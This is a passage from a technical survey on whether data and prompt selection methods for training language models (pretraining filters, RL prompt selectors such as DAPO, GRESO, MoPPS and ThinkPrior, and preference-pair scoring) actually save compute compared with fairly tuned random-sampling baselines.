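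Using the smaller scoring model lowers accuracy only slightly. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a story, training on data selected by the 0.6-billion-parameter scorer gave 59.9% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for the larger scorer and 51.6% for random data. The 7-billion-parameter model also gained 8.4 points over random data on this test, and scoring added only 40% to its training compute.

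The recorded neurons do not depend on the target, so a developer with six targets can score the pool once. Each model's share of the scoring compute then falls to 0.4 of a training run, and NAG needs to reduce training compute by only a factor of 1.4 to break even with random sampling.

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, avoid most of this computation with a method called BETR. They measure how similar a sample of documents is to benchmark examples, then train fastText to recognize the 10% that rank highest. Only fastText has to run on the full corpus, so BETR needs little extra compute beyond embedding the sample. In the NAG experiments, it averaged 48.8%, one point below NAG and 3.9 points above random data. The NAG paper objects that BETR has to train a new classifier and score the pool again for every target,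 but with fastText neither step takes much compute.

When one model was used for all six benchmarks, BETR's average fell to 44.4%, slightly below random sampling, while NAG kept a lead of 3.6 points.

Training on data selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier also beat training on random data, by 2.5 points. By the formula, scoring would add at most about 15% to the training compute. Using that compute on random data instead would add fewer than 5 billion training tokens, which seems unlikely to close the gap. Scores rose 5.8 points on school science questions but fell 1.2 on story endings.

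### PreSelect and its tenfold saving

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Predictive Data Selection* that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion selected tokens outperformed one trained on 300 billion unselected tokens. They call this a tenfold reduction in compute, but that figure is the ratio of the two token counts and excludes the compute used to build their selector, PreSelect.

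PreSelect looks for documents that better models predict better. The researchers took six existing Llama models and ranked them by their average benchmark score. For any document, the score is

score = pairs in which the better model has the lower loss / all pairs

A document's score is the fraction of model pairs in which the better model also predicts the document better. Six models make 15 pairs, so if this holds in 12 of them, the score is 0.8. The hypothesis is that training on documents that separate strong models from weak ones also helps a model learn the relevant abilities.

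The researchers ran all six Llama models on a sample of 900,000 documents. They then trained fastText on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents and 200,000 of the lowest, and used it to select 10% of the pool. Running fastText takes almost no compute, but running the Llama models takes far more, since the largest has 65 billion parameters.

The size range matches the four models of the first Llama series and the two smaller ones of the second. These six models have about 138 billion parameters in total. If the sampled documents average 1,000 tokens, as those in FineWeb-Edu do, scoring the sample takes 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs by the 2N rule, more than the 1.8 × 10^20 needed to train the 1-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens.

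| Compute for one 1-billion-parameter model | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Scoring the sample with six Llama models | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| Training on 30 billion selected tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| PreSelect in total | 4.3 × 10^20 |
| Training on 300 billion unselected tokens | 18 × 10^20 |

When the scoring compute is counted against a single model, PreSelect's tenfold saving shrinks to about fourfold. The saving would be about sixfold if documents were half as long, and a little under threefold if they were twice as long. PreSelect still comfortably beats random sampling, since a random baseline with the same total compute would have about 71 billion tokens, and the selected data did better than 300 billion random tokens.

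The sample also has to be scored only once. For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, scoring would add about 14% to the compute. Shum and colleagues released their fastText scorer, so later users need almost no extra compute and can expect closer to the full tenfold saving, if the scorer works as well on their corpus.

Developing the method took further compute. In early trials, the researchers scored documents with models from several different families, and the selected data did not beat random sampling. They attribute this to differences in how the models respond to the benchmark prompts. Cost tables seldom include failed trials, but someone adapting the method to new models might have to repeat them.

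### BLISS, MATES and DataRater

Some selectors train a small model to predict how much each document would help. MATES (Yu et al., 2024) repeats this throughout pretraining. It measures how single training steps on sample documents change the main model's loss on target data, then trains the small model to predict this effect for the rest of the pool. Yu et al. report that MATES halves the total FLOPs, including those spent on selection, needed to reach a given accuracy compared with random sampling.

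Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, argue that one training step is too short a trial, since a document's effect may depend on what the model learns later. Their method uses two small models. The score model gives each document a weight, and the proxy model trains on the weighted documents in place of the full model. The developer adjusts the score model so that the proxy's loss on validation data goes down:

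choose score weights to minimize: validation loss of the proxy after training on the weighted data

Each adjustment requires an estimate of how a change in the weights would affect the trained proxy. BLISS computes this estimate in three extra steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The full model must also process the documents in this phase, because the proxy learns to imitate its predictions. Afterwards, the score model rates the whole dataset, and the full model continues training on the top 20%.

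Selecting 20% of the tokens means scoring five for each one kept. By the formula, a score model one-thirtieth the size of the trained model would add about 6% to the training compute for that final pass. Preparing the score model would take further compute. The initial training on random data is not overhead, because it is useful training that the random baseline would also include.

Hao and colleagues report that BLISS reached the same performance as MATES 1.7 times faster when training a 1-billion-parameter model. This compares two selectors and does not show how far BLISS is ahead of random sampling. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the data chosen in the 1-billion-parameter experiment, and it scored 1.4% higher than with MATES. Reusing the selection this way adds no scoring compute.

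Hao and colleagues also point out that selectors such as QuRating rely on outside models, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from selection. BLISS starts from scratch, so its results can't depend on knowledge from a judge model whose training someone else paid for.

DataRater, a 2025 method from Google DeepMind, trains its scorer by computing gradients through several updates of other models. The reported saving is at best a little under half of the training compute. That figure accounts for the compute used to run the scorer but not to train it, which took more than half as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model. A developer training only one model of that size would therefore use more compute than with random sampling, but a developer training two could use less.

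### Why the best fraction depends on the training budget

A filter can be too strict even if scoring takes no compute. If a developer keeps only the best 10% of a limited corpus, a long training run has to repeat those examples many times, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) studied this trade-off on models that match images with captions.

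They start from a common formula for the error y after training on n samples:

y = a × n^b + d

Here a and d are constants, and d is the error that remains however long training lasts. The exponent b is negative and measures the quality of the data. For the best tenth of the pool, b was −0.18, so doubling the number of samples lowers the reducible part of the error by 12%. For the fourth-best tenth, b was −0.10, so doubling the number of samples lowers it by 7%.

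Repetition weakens the exponent. After k earlier passes over the same data, it becomes

b(k+1) = b(1) × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repetitions after which the data has lost half of its value. With an assumed τ of 5, the best data falls from −0.18 to −0.09 after five repetitions. Fresh samples from the fourth-best tenth, at −0.10, are then more useful. In the actual fits, the best data fell below that level after its fourth pass.

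The error after k passes combines these exponents:

y(k) = a × n(1)^b(1) × [n(2)/n(1)]^b(2) × … × [n(k)/n(k−1)]^b(k) + d

n(j) is the total number of samples seen by the end of pass j. When the developer mixes several groups of equal size, the formula uses the average of their exponents. The half-life τ grows in proportion to the number of groups, because training also compares each pair with the others in the pool, and a pool twice as large allows four times as many comparisons. The researchers could therefore predict the result of a mixture from training runs on each group alone.

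For a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, the best choice changed with the budget:

| Samples seen in training | Best fraction to keep | Passes over the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | 10% | up to 8 |
| 100 to 350 million | 20% | 4 to 14 |
| Above 350 million | 30% | 9 or more |

These are predictions for accuracy on ImageNet, and test runs on the mixtures agreed with them.

A second test used the filtering rule behind LAION, a public dataset. The rule keeps about 10% of the pool. At 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the filtered data beat the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool did better. By then, each filtered pair had been used about 35 times, and each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

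The crossover would probably come after more passes in a larger pool, because the half-life grows with pool size. Goyal and colleagues used only one batch size, and they warn that the constants may change for pools a hundred times larger.

### What the budget leaves out

The analysis measures compute by the number of samples seen in training and leaves out scoring, which is a large omission at the budgets in the table. Scoring 128 million pairs would take as much compute as training on 43 million, even with a scoring model the same size as the trained one.

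One of the tested filters used a much larger model, CLIP L/14, to select data for the small CLIP B/32. The larger model has several times as many parameters and divides each image into 256 patches instead of 49. By a rough count that includes the captions, scoring one pair takes about four times as much compute as training the small model on it. Scoring the whole pool would then take as much compute as training on about 500 million pairs.

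If a developer applied the LAION rule with that scoring model and trained on 128 million samples, an unfiltered run with the same total compute would train on about 630 million, well past the point at which the unfiltered pool overtook the filtered one. Strict filtering helps most in short runs, but scoring also takes the largest share of the compute in those runs, unless the scores are reused for several models.

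### Later evidence on how much to keep

For language models, Mizrahi and colleagues also find that larger budgets favor looser filters, though the change is gradual. In their fits, the best fraction of the data to keep is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.25 on one corpus and 0.14 on another. If 10% were best for a small run, the best fraction for a run with a thousand times the compute would be 56% on the first corpus and 26% on the second.

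*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (October 2025) reports no clear trend. The two results may disagree less than they seem to. With an exponent of 0.14, compute has to grow about 140-fold before the best fraction doubles, so a study that tests only a few fractions over a narrower range of budgets could easily miss the change. The studies may also differ in how well their classifiers rank documents and how much their training runs repeat data.

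In the NAG experiments, the effect of a stricter filter depended on the ranking. With the training budget fixed at 30 billion tokens, keeping 5% of the pool instead of 20% meant about four passes over the kept data. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose by 1.8 points with NAG's ranking, but fell by 0.5 with BETR's and by 0.7 with random subsets. A developer therefore can't reuse the best fraction from another project's filter, even at the same budget. If the exponents are right, a developer can't choose the fraction from small runs either, because the one that does best there will be too small for the full run.

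## Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning, where scoring means generating answers

Pretraining filters score text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data by answering prompts, so the direct way to test whether a prompt is useful is to have the model answer it several times. Generating those answers often takes most of the training time. A selector that generates answers and then discards the useless ones gains little over random sampling that generates the same number of answers. To save more, a selector must predict which prompts will be useful before the model has answered them in full.

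### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G answers, called rollouts. A checking program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i is

A(i) = (reward of i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

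Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one has −0.54. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. These are called silent groups, and the others are called mixed groups.

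If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, is 99% for a prompt the model solves half the time and 34% for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that the squared advantages in a mixed group of G rollouts always add up to G − 1, however many answers are correct. By this measure, a prompt's difficulty matters only because it changes how often the group is mixed.

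The chance of getting a mixed group also depends on group size. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the chance is 56% with 16 rollouts and 81% with 32. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes filters with a fixed group size for discarding hard prompts that more rollouts would have made useful.

Silent groups are common. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Act Only When It Pays* that the share of prompts giving mixed groups fell to about 20% late in training for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trains agents on simulated household tasks, silent groups averaged 42% of the total and ranged from 10% to 90% during training.

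### Why FLOPs understate the cost of rollouts

By the 2N and 6N rules, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. But generation takes far longer, because the model produces each answer one token at a time and uses the processors inefficiently.

In one run, Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a selector that kept the share of mixed groups above 70%. Under the rules, generation at that share accounts for at most about a third of the combined FLOPs for generation and updates, but it took 25.2 of the run's 37.9 hours, or two-thirds. Hours and rollouts are therefore more informative than FLOPs in the comparisons below.

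### The comparison at equal rollouts

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, includes a filter called dynamic sampling. The model answers each prompt in a batch several times. The system drops the prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and the model answers more prompts until the batch is full.

If an update needs B mixed groups and a fraction q of prompts produce one, dynamic sampling has to generate answers to B/q prompts on average. With G answers per prompt, that takes G × B/q rollouts.

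A random baseline with a batch of B/q prompts and no filter generates as many rollouts as the filtered method. On average, q × B/q = B of its groups are mixed, and they come from the same distribution of prompts. The other groups have zero advantages, so they add nothing to the gradient, and the two methods have the same expected sum of gradients. If B is 512 and q is 25%, both methods generate answers to 2,048 prompts and train on about 512 of them.

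Two differences remain. First, the filter avoids running the update on groups with zero advantages, though a developer can get the same saving without a filter by leaving those groups out of the computation. Second, GRPO averages the loss over prompts, so it divides the same sum by B/q for the random batch instead of B, which multiplies the gradient by q. With plain gradient descent, raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/q would undo this. Adam already cancels most of the factor because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

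Skipping updates saves only a modest share of training time when generation takes most of it. Zheng and colleagues report that training a 7-billion-parameter model with dynamic sampling took 178.0 hours, of which updates took 16.1. If a third of the groups were mixed on average, updating on all of them would have taken about 48 hours, so the filter would have reduced total time by around 15%. Measured in FLOPs, the saving would be 50%.

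Updates can also be the bottleneck. Xu, Savani and colleagues point out in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that generation is easy to spread over many processors and needs little memory, while updates need a lot of memory and communication. They generate many rollouts and train on a chosen subset. Developers who are limited by updates have more to gain from discarding answers they have already generated.

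### Discarded answers in a real run

In practice, dynamic sampling can use rollouts less efficiently than a large random batch, because it draws prompts in blocks and discards surplus mixed groups. Sha and colleagues counted every answer in their DAPO tests, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 60 updates. The last column is calculated for a random baseline with the same number of rollouts and the same share of silent groups.

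| Answers | Dynamic sampling | Random batches |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 8,256 | 8,256 |
| In silent groups | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| In mixed groups but discarded | 1,091 | 0 |
| In mixed groups and used for updates | 3,840 | 4,931 |

The random baseline would learn from 28% more answers. To get the 3,840 that dynamic sampling used, it would need only about 6,430 rollouts.

The study did not include this baseline. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, DAPO reached 60.5% and the random run reached 54.5%, but DAPO generated about 138 answers per update, more than twice the random run's 64.

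### When the two methods are not equivalent

The derivation assumes that the reward is the only source of gradient. GRPO's original objective also has a KL penalty, which pulls the model toward a frozen reference model and applies even to silent groups. In the random batch, normalization multiplies the reward gradient by q but leaves the average penalty about the same size, so the penalty is 1/q times as strong relative to the reward, or five times as strong at q = 20%. Multiplying the penalty's weight by q would restore the balance.

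DAPO has no KL penalty, and neither do Sha and colleagues' main experiments, so the assumption holds for them in this respect. The objectives stated by Zheng and colleagues and in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both include the penalty.

The assumption also fails in DAPO, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of very long answers, so a group of eight correct answers can still have unequal rewards. DAPO's filter checks only correctness and drops that group. Random sampling would keep the group and train the model to prefer the shorter answers.

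The hyperparameters also have to match. DAPO splits each set of 8,192 rollouts into 16 smaller batches and makes an update on each. If the random baseline generated four times as many rollouts but kept the smaller batches the same size, it would make 64 updates, each with about a quarter of the useful answers. It might do better or worse, but it would be a different training run. Since q falls during training, the random batch also has to grow to keep the number of mixed groups constant.

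### Dynamic sampling per update and per hour

In the DAPO experiments, dynamic sampling was the last of several cumulative changes, and adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The paper gives no rollout counts. The run without dynamic sampling did not get larger batches to compensate, so the gain may come entirely from having more mixed groups in each update.

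*DAPO* argues that the extra rollouts add little time. When all processors wait for the longest answers, additional short answers can fill the idle time. The paper reports that total training time hardly changed and that the model reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

Zheng and colleagues' measurements do not fit this explanation. In their 7-billion-parameter run with dynamic sampling, generation took 155.9 of 178.0 hours, and avoiding useless prompts cut generation to 65.5 hours. Extra rollouts added a lot of time on their system, though they may not have on ByteDance's.

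*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and increased the computation needed for sampling. But the filter it describes can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and keep the wrong ones, whereas DAPO keeps or drops all the answers to a prompt together. The result is therefore little evidence about DAPO.

### GRESO: skipping prompts that were silent before

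Zheng and colleagues' selector, GRESO, uses the results of earlier epochs to decide which prompts to skip. In their measurements, more than 90% of the silent prompts in an epoch had also been silent in an earlier one. About 20% of previously silent prompts became useful again, so GRESO skips prompts with some probability instead of removing them:

probability of skipping = 1 − e^z

Here z is the number of silent groups in a row that the prompt has just produced, and e is an exploration rate between 0 and 1. With e at 0.5, GRESO skips a prompt half the time after one silent group and 87.5% of the time after three in a row. It adjusts e during training to keep silent groups near 25% of the total, with separate rates for prompts that are too easy and prompts that are too hard.

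The prediction needs no extra rollouts, since it uses rewards from training. But it can't help in the first epoch, when no prompt has a history.

| Model | Method | Rollouts to best checkpoint | Hours for 1,000 updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 7.6 million | 52.6 | 48.4 |
| | GRESO | 3.3 million | 37.9 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Dynamic sampling | 2.4 million | 101.9 | 61.0 |
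| | GRESO | 1.6 million | 72.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dynamic sampling | 13.1 million | 178.0 | 57.8 |
| | GRESO | 6.3 million | 88.3 | 57.5 |

The hours are a safer measure than the rollouts. Zheng and colleagues count rollouts only up to the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, so a run that happens to peak early appears to need fewer rollouts. By this count, GRESO reduced rollouts by 57% for the first model, but it reduced total hours by only 28%.

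The table has no random baseline with equal rollouts. But by the derivation, a random run with larger batches would need about as many rollouts as dynamic sampling for the same updates, so GRESO's saving over dynamic sampling is indirect evidence of a saving over random sampling. It probably overestimates that saving, because GRESO also generates smaller blocks when a batch is nearly full, which avoids surplus groups that a random baseline wouldn't discard.

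### MoPPS: equal rollouts for the selector and random sampling

Qu and colleagues' selector, MoPPS, keeps two numbers for each prompt, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. These define a Beta probability distribution over the prompt's success rate. Before each update, MoPPS draws a random success rate from each candidate's distribution and picks the prompts whose draws are closest to 50%. Draws for prompts with little history vary widely, so MoPPS can still pick them.

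After training on a prompt, MoPPS adds the new results and discounts the old ones:

new α = λ × α + (1 − λ) × 1 + successes

β changes in the same way with failures. If the model gets six of eight answers right, α becomes 7 and β becomes 3, for an estimated success rate of 70%. If it then gets all eight right and λ is 0.5, α becomes 12 and β becomes 2, and the estimate rises to 86%.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two models trained on the MATH dataset.

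| Selector | 1.5B model | Rollouts | 7B model | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.6 | 737,000 | 59.3 | 287,000 |
| MoPPS | 51.8 | 737,000 | 62.2 | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0 | 2,933,000 | 62.4 | 1,147,000 |

MoPPS beat random sampling by about three points with the same number of rollouts, and its predictions take almost no time to compute. The comparison is therefore close to compute-matched, but it doesn't account for answer length. A selector that favors harder prompts may get longer answers, which take more compute per rollout.

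The comparison between random and dynamic sampling is much less even, since dynamic sampling got four times as many rollouts. Random sampling might have scored higher with the same number, but Qu and colleagues report that its performance collapsed on MATH. They suspect that the model's answers became too uniform. DAPO includes a separate change to the training objective, Clip-Higher, to prevent this problem. Adding Clip-Higher to the random baseline would show how much of MoPPS's lead comes from better prompts and how much from avoiding the collapse.

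Qu and colleagues also tried giving MoPPS a head start by having the base model answer every prompt before training. Including these rollouts raised the total from 737,000 to 797,000, and the final average was 51.7, no better than without them.

On Countdown, a number puzzle, MoPPS reached the accuracy of random sampling up to 1.8 times faster and needed 21% as many rollouts as dynamic sampling. It also beat random sampling by 6.8 points when training used PPO, an older algorithm, with one answer per prompt. That setup has no groups, so avoiding silent groups can't explain the gain.

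### ThinkPrior: paying another model for the first estimates

Selectors that learn from history have little data to learn from in short runs. Sha and colleagues tested MoPPS and GRESO over 60 updates. In the first ten, 43% of groups were silent with MoPPS and 41% with GRESO, compared with 38% with random sampling. Each figure averages only three runs, but neither selector had an early advantage.

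ThinkPrior gets its first estimates from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which answers every prompt 16 times before training. It gives these 16 answers the weight of four from the model being trained, then adds that model's own results as training proceeds. It ranks prompts by the chance of a mixed group, averaged over the uncertainty in the success rate. With eight rollouts, a prompt with a success rate firmly established at 50% scores 99%, while one about which nothing is known scores 78%, because the model may always or never solve it.

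Starting the selector with the estimates cut silent groups in the first ten updates by 55%, compared with starting it from no information. Accuracy hardly changed, with a difference on MATH500 of 0.7 points over 16 runs of each version (confidence interval −2.2 to 3.5). A lower share of silent groups is therefore weak evidence of a better model.

Combined with DAPO, ThinkPrior reduced rollouts by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, with no change in accuracy. The trainer discarded even more mixed groups than before; if it had generated only what it needed, the saving would have been about 16%. A random batch of the right size would have produced the same number of useful answers with fewer rollouts, about 6,430.

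The saving also excludes the smaller model's work, which Sha and colleagues account for separately. The smaller model generated 4,000 answers to save 875 from the 7-billion-parameter model. If the answers are equally long and compute is proportional to model size, generating those 4,000 takes as much compute as about 1,700 answers from the larger model, so two runs would have to use them to make up for it.

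A larger pool takes more preparation. With 1,200 prompts, the smaller model wrote 19,200 answers. Over 200 updates, ThinkPrior got about 1,000 more useful answers than the version without prior estimates, which would have needed roughly 1,900 extra rollouts to catch up. By the same conversion, the preparation is equivalent to about 8,200 rollouts, so it would take four or five runs to save that many.

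Shorter answers could reduce the computation needed for such estimates. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) choose a fixed subset of prompts before training. They score each prompt by how much the question raises the likelihood of the opening part of an answer. SHIFT, an earlier method that needs complete answers, used 3.7 to 9.1 times as much computation as their selector, LIFT. LIFT had the best average in three of six settings. These ratios compare two selectors, so they don't show whether LIFT's benefit over random sampling justifies the computation it uses.

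### Stopping a group after a few rollouts

A developer can also test each prompt with a few rollouts and generate the rest only if the results are promising. Pilot-Commit, the method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), does this and keeps the test rollouts of the selected prompts for training.

Suppose groups have 16 rollouts, a quarter of the prompts have a success rate of 50%, and the model always or never solves the rest. Filtering full groups, or sampling at random, takes 64 rollouts for each mixed group, meaning one with both successes and failures. The developer could instead generate four pilot rollouts per prompt and complete the group only if the pilot is mixed, which happens for seven-eighths of the useful prompts. This takes about 18 pilot rollouts for every prompt that passes and 12 more to complete its group. The total of about 30 is less than half of 64, and random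 sampling has no equivalent saving.

Screening with pilot rollouts risks losing hard prompts. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, four pilot rollouts all fail in 81% of cases, although a full group of 16 would contain both successes and failures 56% of the time. Pilot-Commit sets its limits to favor hard prompts over easy ones, but it can identify a hard prompt only if at least one pilot rollout succeeds.

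Several other methods divide up a rollout budget in similar ways:

- *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops generating for a group once a few rollouts have made its outcome clear, and can work alongside a prompt selector.
- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict success rates from recent rollouts and divide a fixed number of new ones among the prompts in a batch.
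- *FEAST* (2026) gives more rollouts to prompts with more varied results, and counts every rollout toward the budget, including pilots and silent groups.

*CERO* (2026) has an especially useful control that isolates the benefit of choosing prompts. It keeps the selector's group sizes and spending schedule but assigns the prompts at random. The selector's share of mixed groups was 4.6 points higher than the control's, but the ThinkPrior results show that such gains need not raise accuracy.

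*SPEED-RL* (2025) aims to reduce training hours directly, and argues that earlier methods of choosing prompts by difficulty had not yet reduced them substantially. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) combines selection with rollout replay, which trains on stored answers again. Replay reduces generation even when prompts are chosen at random, so a fair comparison would use replay with random sampling too.

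### Scoring pairs for preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In Direct Preference Optimization, a common version, the model learns to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen reference model does. An update takes about 8N FLOPs per token, 6N for training and 2N for running the reference model.

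Suppose a developer already has labeled pairs and ranks them with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If it has M parameters, scoring takes 2M per token. The break-even formula becomes

g = f + M/(4NE)

With equal-sized models and one epoch, keeping the best 20% of the pairs costs as much as training on a random 45%.

If the model first has to write the answers, selection requires generating and scoring them for the whole pool, while random sampling requires this only for the prompts used in training. When the reward model also supplies the labels, both methods need its scores. Under the same assumptions, a random sample matched on FLOPs is then 47% of the pool. Matched on hours, it would be larger, because generation is slow for the compute it uses. If people label the pairs, labels are the scarce resource, so it is more useful to compare the methods on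 equal amounts of data.

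## How to set up a fair comparison

A fair comparison tests a model trained on selected data against the best model that the same resources could produce without the selector. Published results disagree partly because researchers counted different costs, measured them in different units and put different amounts of work into the random baseline. A developer can make these choices before the first training run.

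### Stating the claim

The claim that selection saves compute can be tested only if it specifies the pool, the model, the test, the budget and the number of models that will share the scores. For example, a developer might claim that, for a single 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity selection gives higher accuracy on GSM8k than random sampling with the same total GPU-hours. A selector that loses this comparison for one model may win it when twenty models share the scores, so a developer who chooses the number of models after seeing the results can often find one that favors selection.

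The claim also has to fix either the budget or the accuracy. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that two results are comparable only if researchers tuned both for the same goal, such as the shortest time to a result or the lowest error in a fixed time. The choice of goal can reverse the outcome. In the CAP experiments, random data reached 69.4 on GSM8k with a smaller budget than selection needed, but selection probably gave the higher score at a larger budget.

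### Listing every cost

The selector's bill should include all the work that random sampling doesn't need.

| Cost | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up runs | Training whose only purpose is to produce scores | LESS trains for four epochs on 5% of the pool |
| Reference models | Training them and running them | JEST's reference model adds 12.5% of SigLIP's compute |
| Passes over the pool | Every pass, including those on rejected examples | IFD takes two forward passes per example |
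| Judge calls | Instructions, example, verdict and failed calls | A 70B model's work took two-thirds of the filtering compute in *Deep Ignorance* |
| Tuning the selector | Trial selections and the training runs that test them | Trying three selectors on Alpaca cost ten times as much as full training |
| Discarded data | Answers that the model generates but never trains on | DAPO used 3,840 of 8,256 answers |

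When counting the compute used for selection, a developer can leave out the pretraining of a public judge or embedding model, because that model exists whether or not anyone selects data with it. The compute used to run the model over the pool still counts. If scoring uses extra data, such as a curated collection used to train a reference model, the random baseline should be able to train on that data too.

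The compute used to tune a selector is the easiest to overlook. A developer can tell whether one version beats another only by training a model on each selection, so a few trials can take more compute than the scoring.

When the compute a method uses is hard to measure, the estimate should err in favor of the method that loses. Liu and Han assigned zero scoring time to three selectors they had not timed, and Kaddour and colleagues left out the training of RHO-loss's reference model. Both omissions helped the selectors, which lost anyway, so they can't explain the result. The same omissions would be a serious flaw in a study that found in favor of selection.

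### Choosing the unit

FLOP counts don't depend on the hardware. But FLOPs have no universal definition, and counting them leaves out memory access, communication between processors and idle time (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*). FLOP counts also don't reflect that some operations are easier to run in parallel than others (*The Framework Tax*, 2023).

Time includes these effects, and on rented hardware it is proportional to cost. But background processes or a different clock rate can change how long a run takes on the same machine. Kaddour and colleagues avoided this by converting the time of every run to the speed of one reference machine.

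The units disagree most in four situations:

- Generation is slow for the FLOPs it uses, so a judge that writes explanations looks cheaper in FLOPs than in hours.
- Idle processors cost little to use, but the random baseline could train on them too. The exception is hardware that can run a scoring model but lacks the memory for training.
- Parallel scoring shortens the wait without reducing the work. The inventors of RHO-loss had in mind a setup in which extra workers score candidates while training continues. If eight processors train and eight more score, the random baseline should get all sixteen.
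- API prices say little about FLOPs, but they are what the developer pays.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ranking of two models can reverse when the cost measure changes, and that researchers can mislead readers, perhaps without knowing it, by reporting only the favorable measure. The main comparison should measure cost in whichever resource the developer would run out of first. Reporting both FLOPs and processor-hours lets readers check whether the result depends on the choice of measure.

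### Giving the scoring budget to strong baselines

A random subset of the same size is only one possible baseline. Once the selector's scoring budget goes to the baseline, a developer has several ways to spend it:

- Train on a larger random subset for the same number of epochs.
- Draw equally from each source in the pool instead of uniformly.
- Draw a fresh random subset for every epoch.
- Train on all the data for fewer epochs.
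- If examples of the target task are available, retrieve similar data with a word-overlap method such as BM25, which takes almost no compute.

If a source runs out during source-balanced sampling, Ivison and colleagues divide its unused share equally among the rest. Suppose the subset should have 30,000 examples and the pool has two large sources and one with 3,000 examples. Each source starts with a quota of 10,000. The small source falls 7,000 short, so the other two supply 13,500 each.

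An existing hand-made mixture is another useful baseline. At 326,000 examples, the official Tülu 2 mixture averaged 49.5 points, between balanced random sampling at 47.5 and RDS+ at 50.9. RDS+ therefore beat the hand-made mixture by only 1.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random sampling. On the later Tülu 3 pool, the official mixture scored 73.3, below balanced random sampling at 74.7, so a hand-made mixture can't replace the random baseline.

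The baseline doesn't have to use the whole budget. If training on a small random subset gives a better model than training on a larger one, the smaller run should be the baseline. The developer should choose the baseline using validation data and keep the test set for the final comparison, because picking the best of several noisy test results would overstate the baseline's performance.

Subsets should match in tokens as well as in number of examples. The developer should run the baselines instead of copying published scores. Liu and Han note that two papers with the same network and supposedly the same settings reported full-data ImageNet accuracies of 73.5% and 73.1%. That gap is larger than some claimed gains from selection.

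### Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run

Each budget needs a separate run, with a learning-rate schedule that finishes when the budget does. A model that stops partway through its schedule misses the small updates at the end, so its score is a poor guide to what a shorter run could have reached. Suppose a selector trains for 1,500 updates and the random baseline for 4,000, both on the common cosine schedule. At update 1,500, the baseline's learning rate is still 69% of its peak.

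Kaddour and colleagues say that the learning rate schedule should use the same unit as the budget. If the budget is 12 hours, the learning rate should reach its minimum after 12 hours, however many updates the method makes in that time.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*) found the same problem when they compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates. The loss curves crossed several times as the learning rate fell, so the optimizer with the lowest loss partway through training could differ from the one with the lowest loss at the end.

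### Tuning every method equally

Wen and colleagues also show how much an untuned baseline can distort a result. Several papers had claimed that new optimizers trained language models up to twice as fast as a baseline recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe also made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. Against a fully tuned baseline, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The savings reported for many data selectors are of a similar size.

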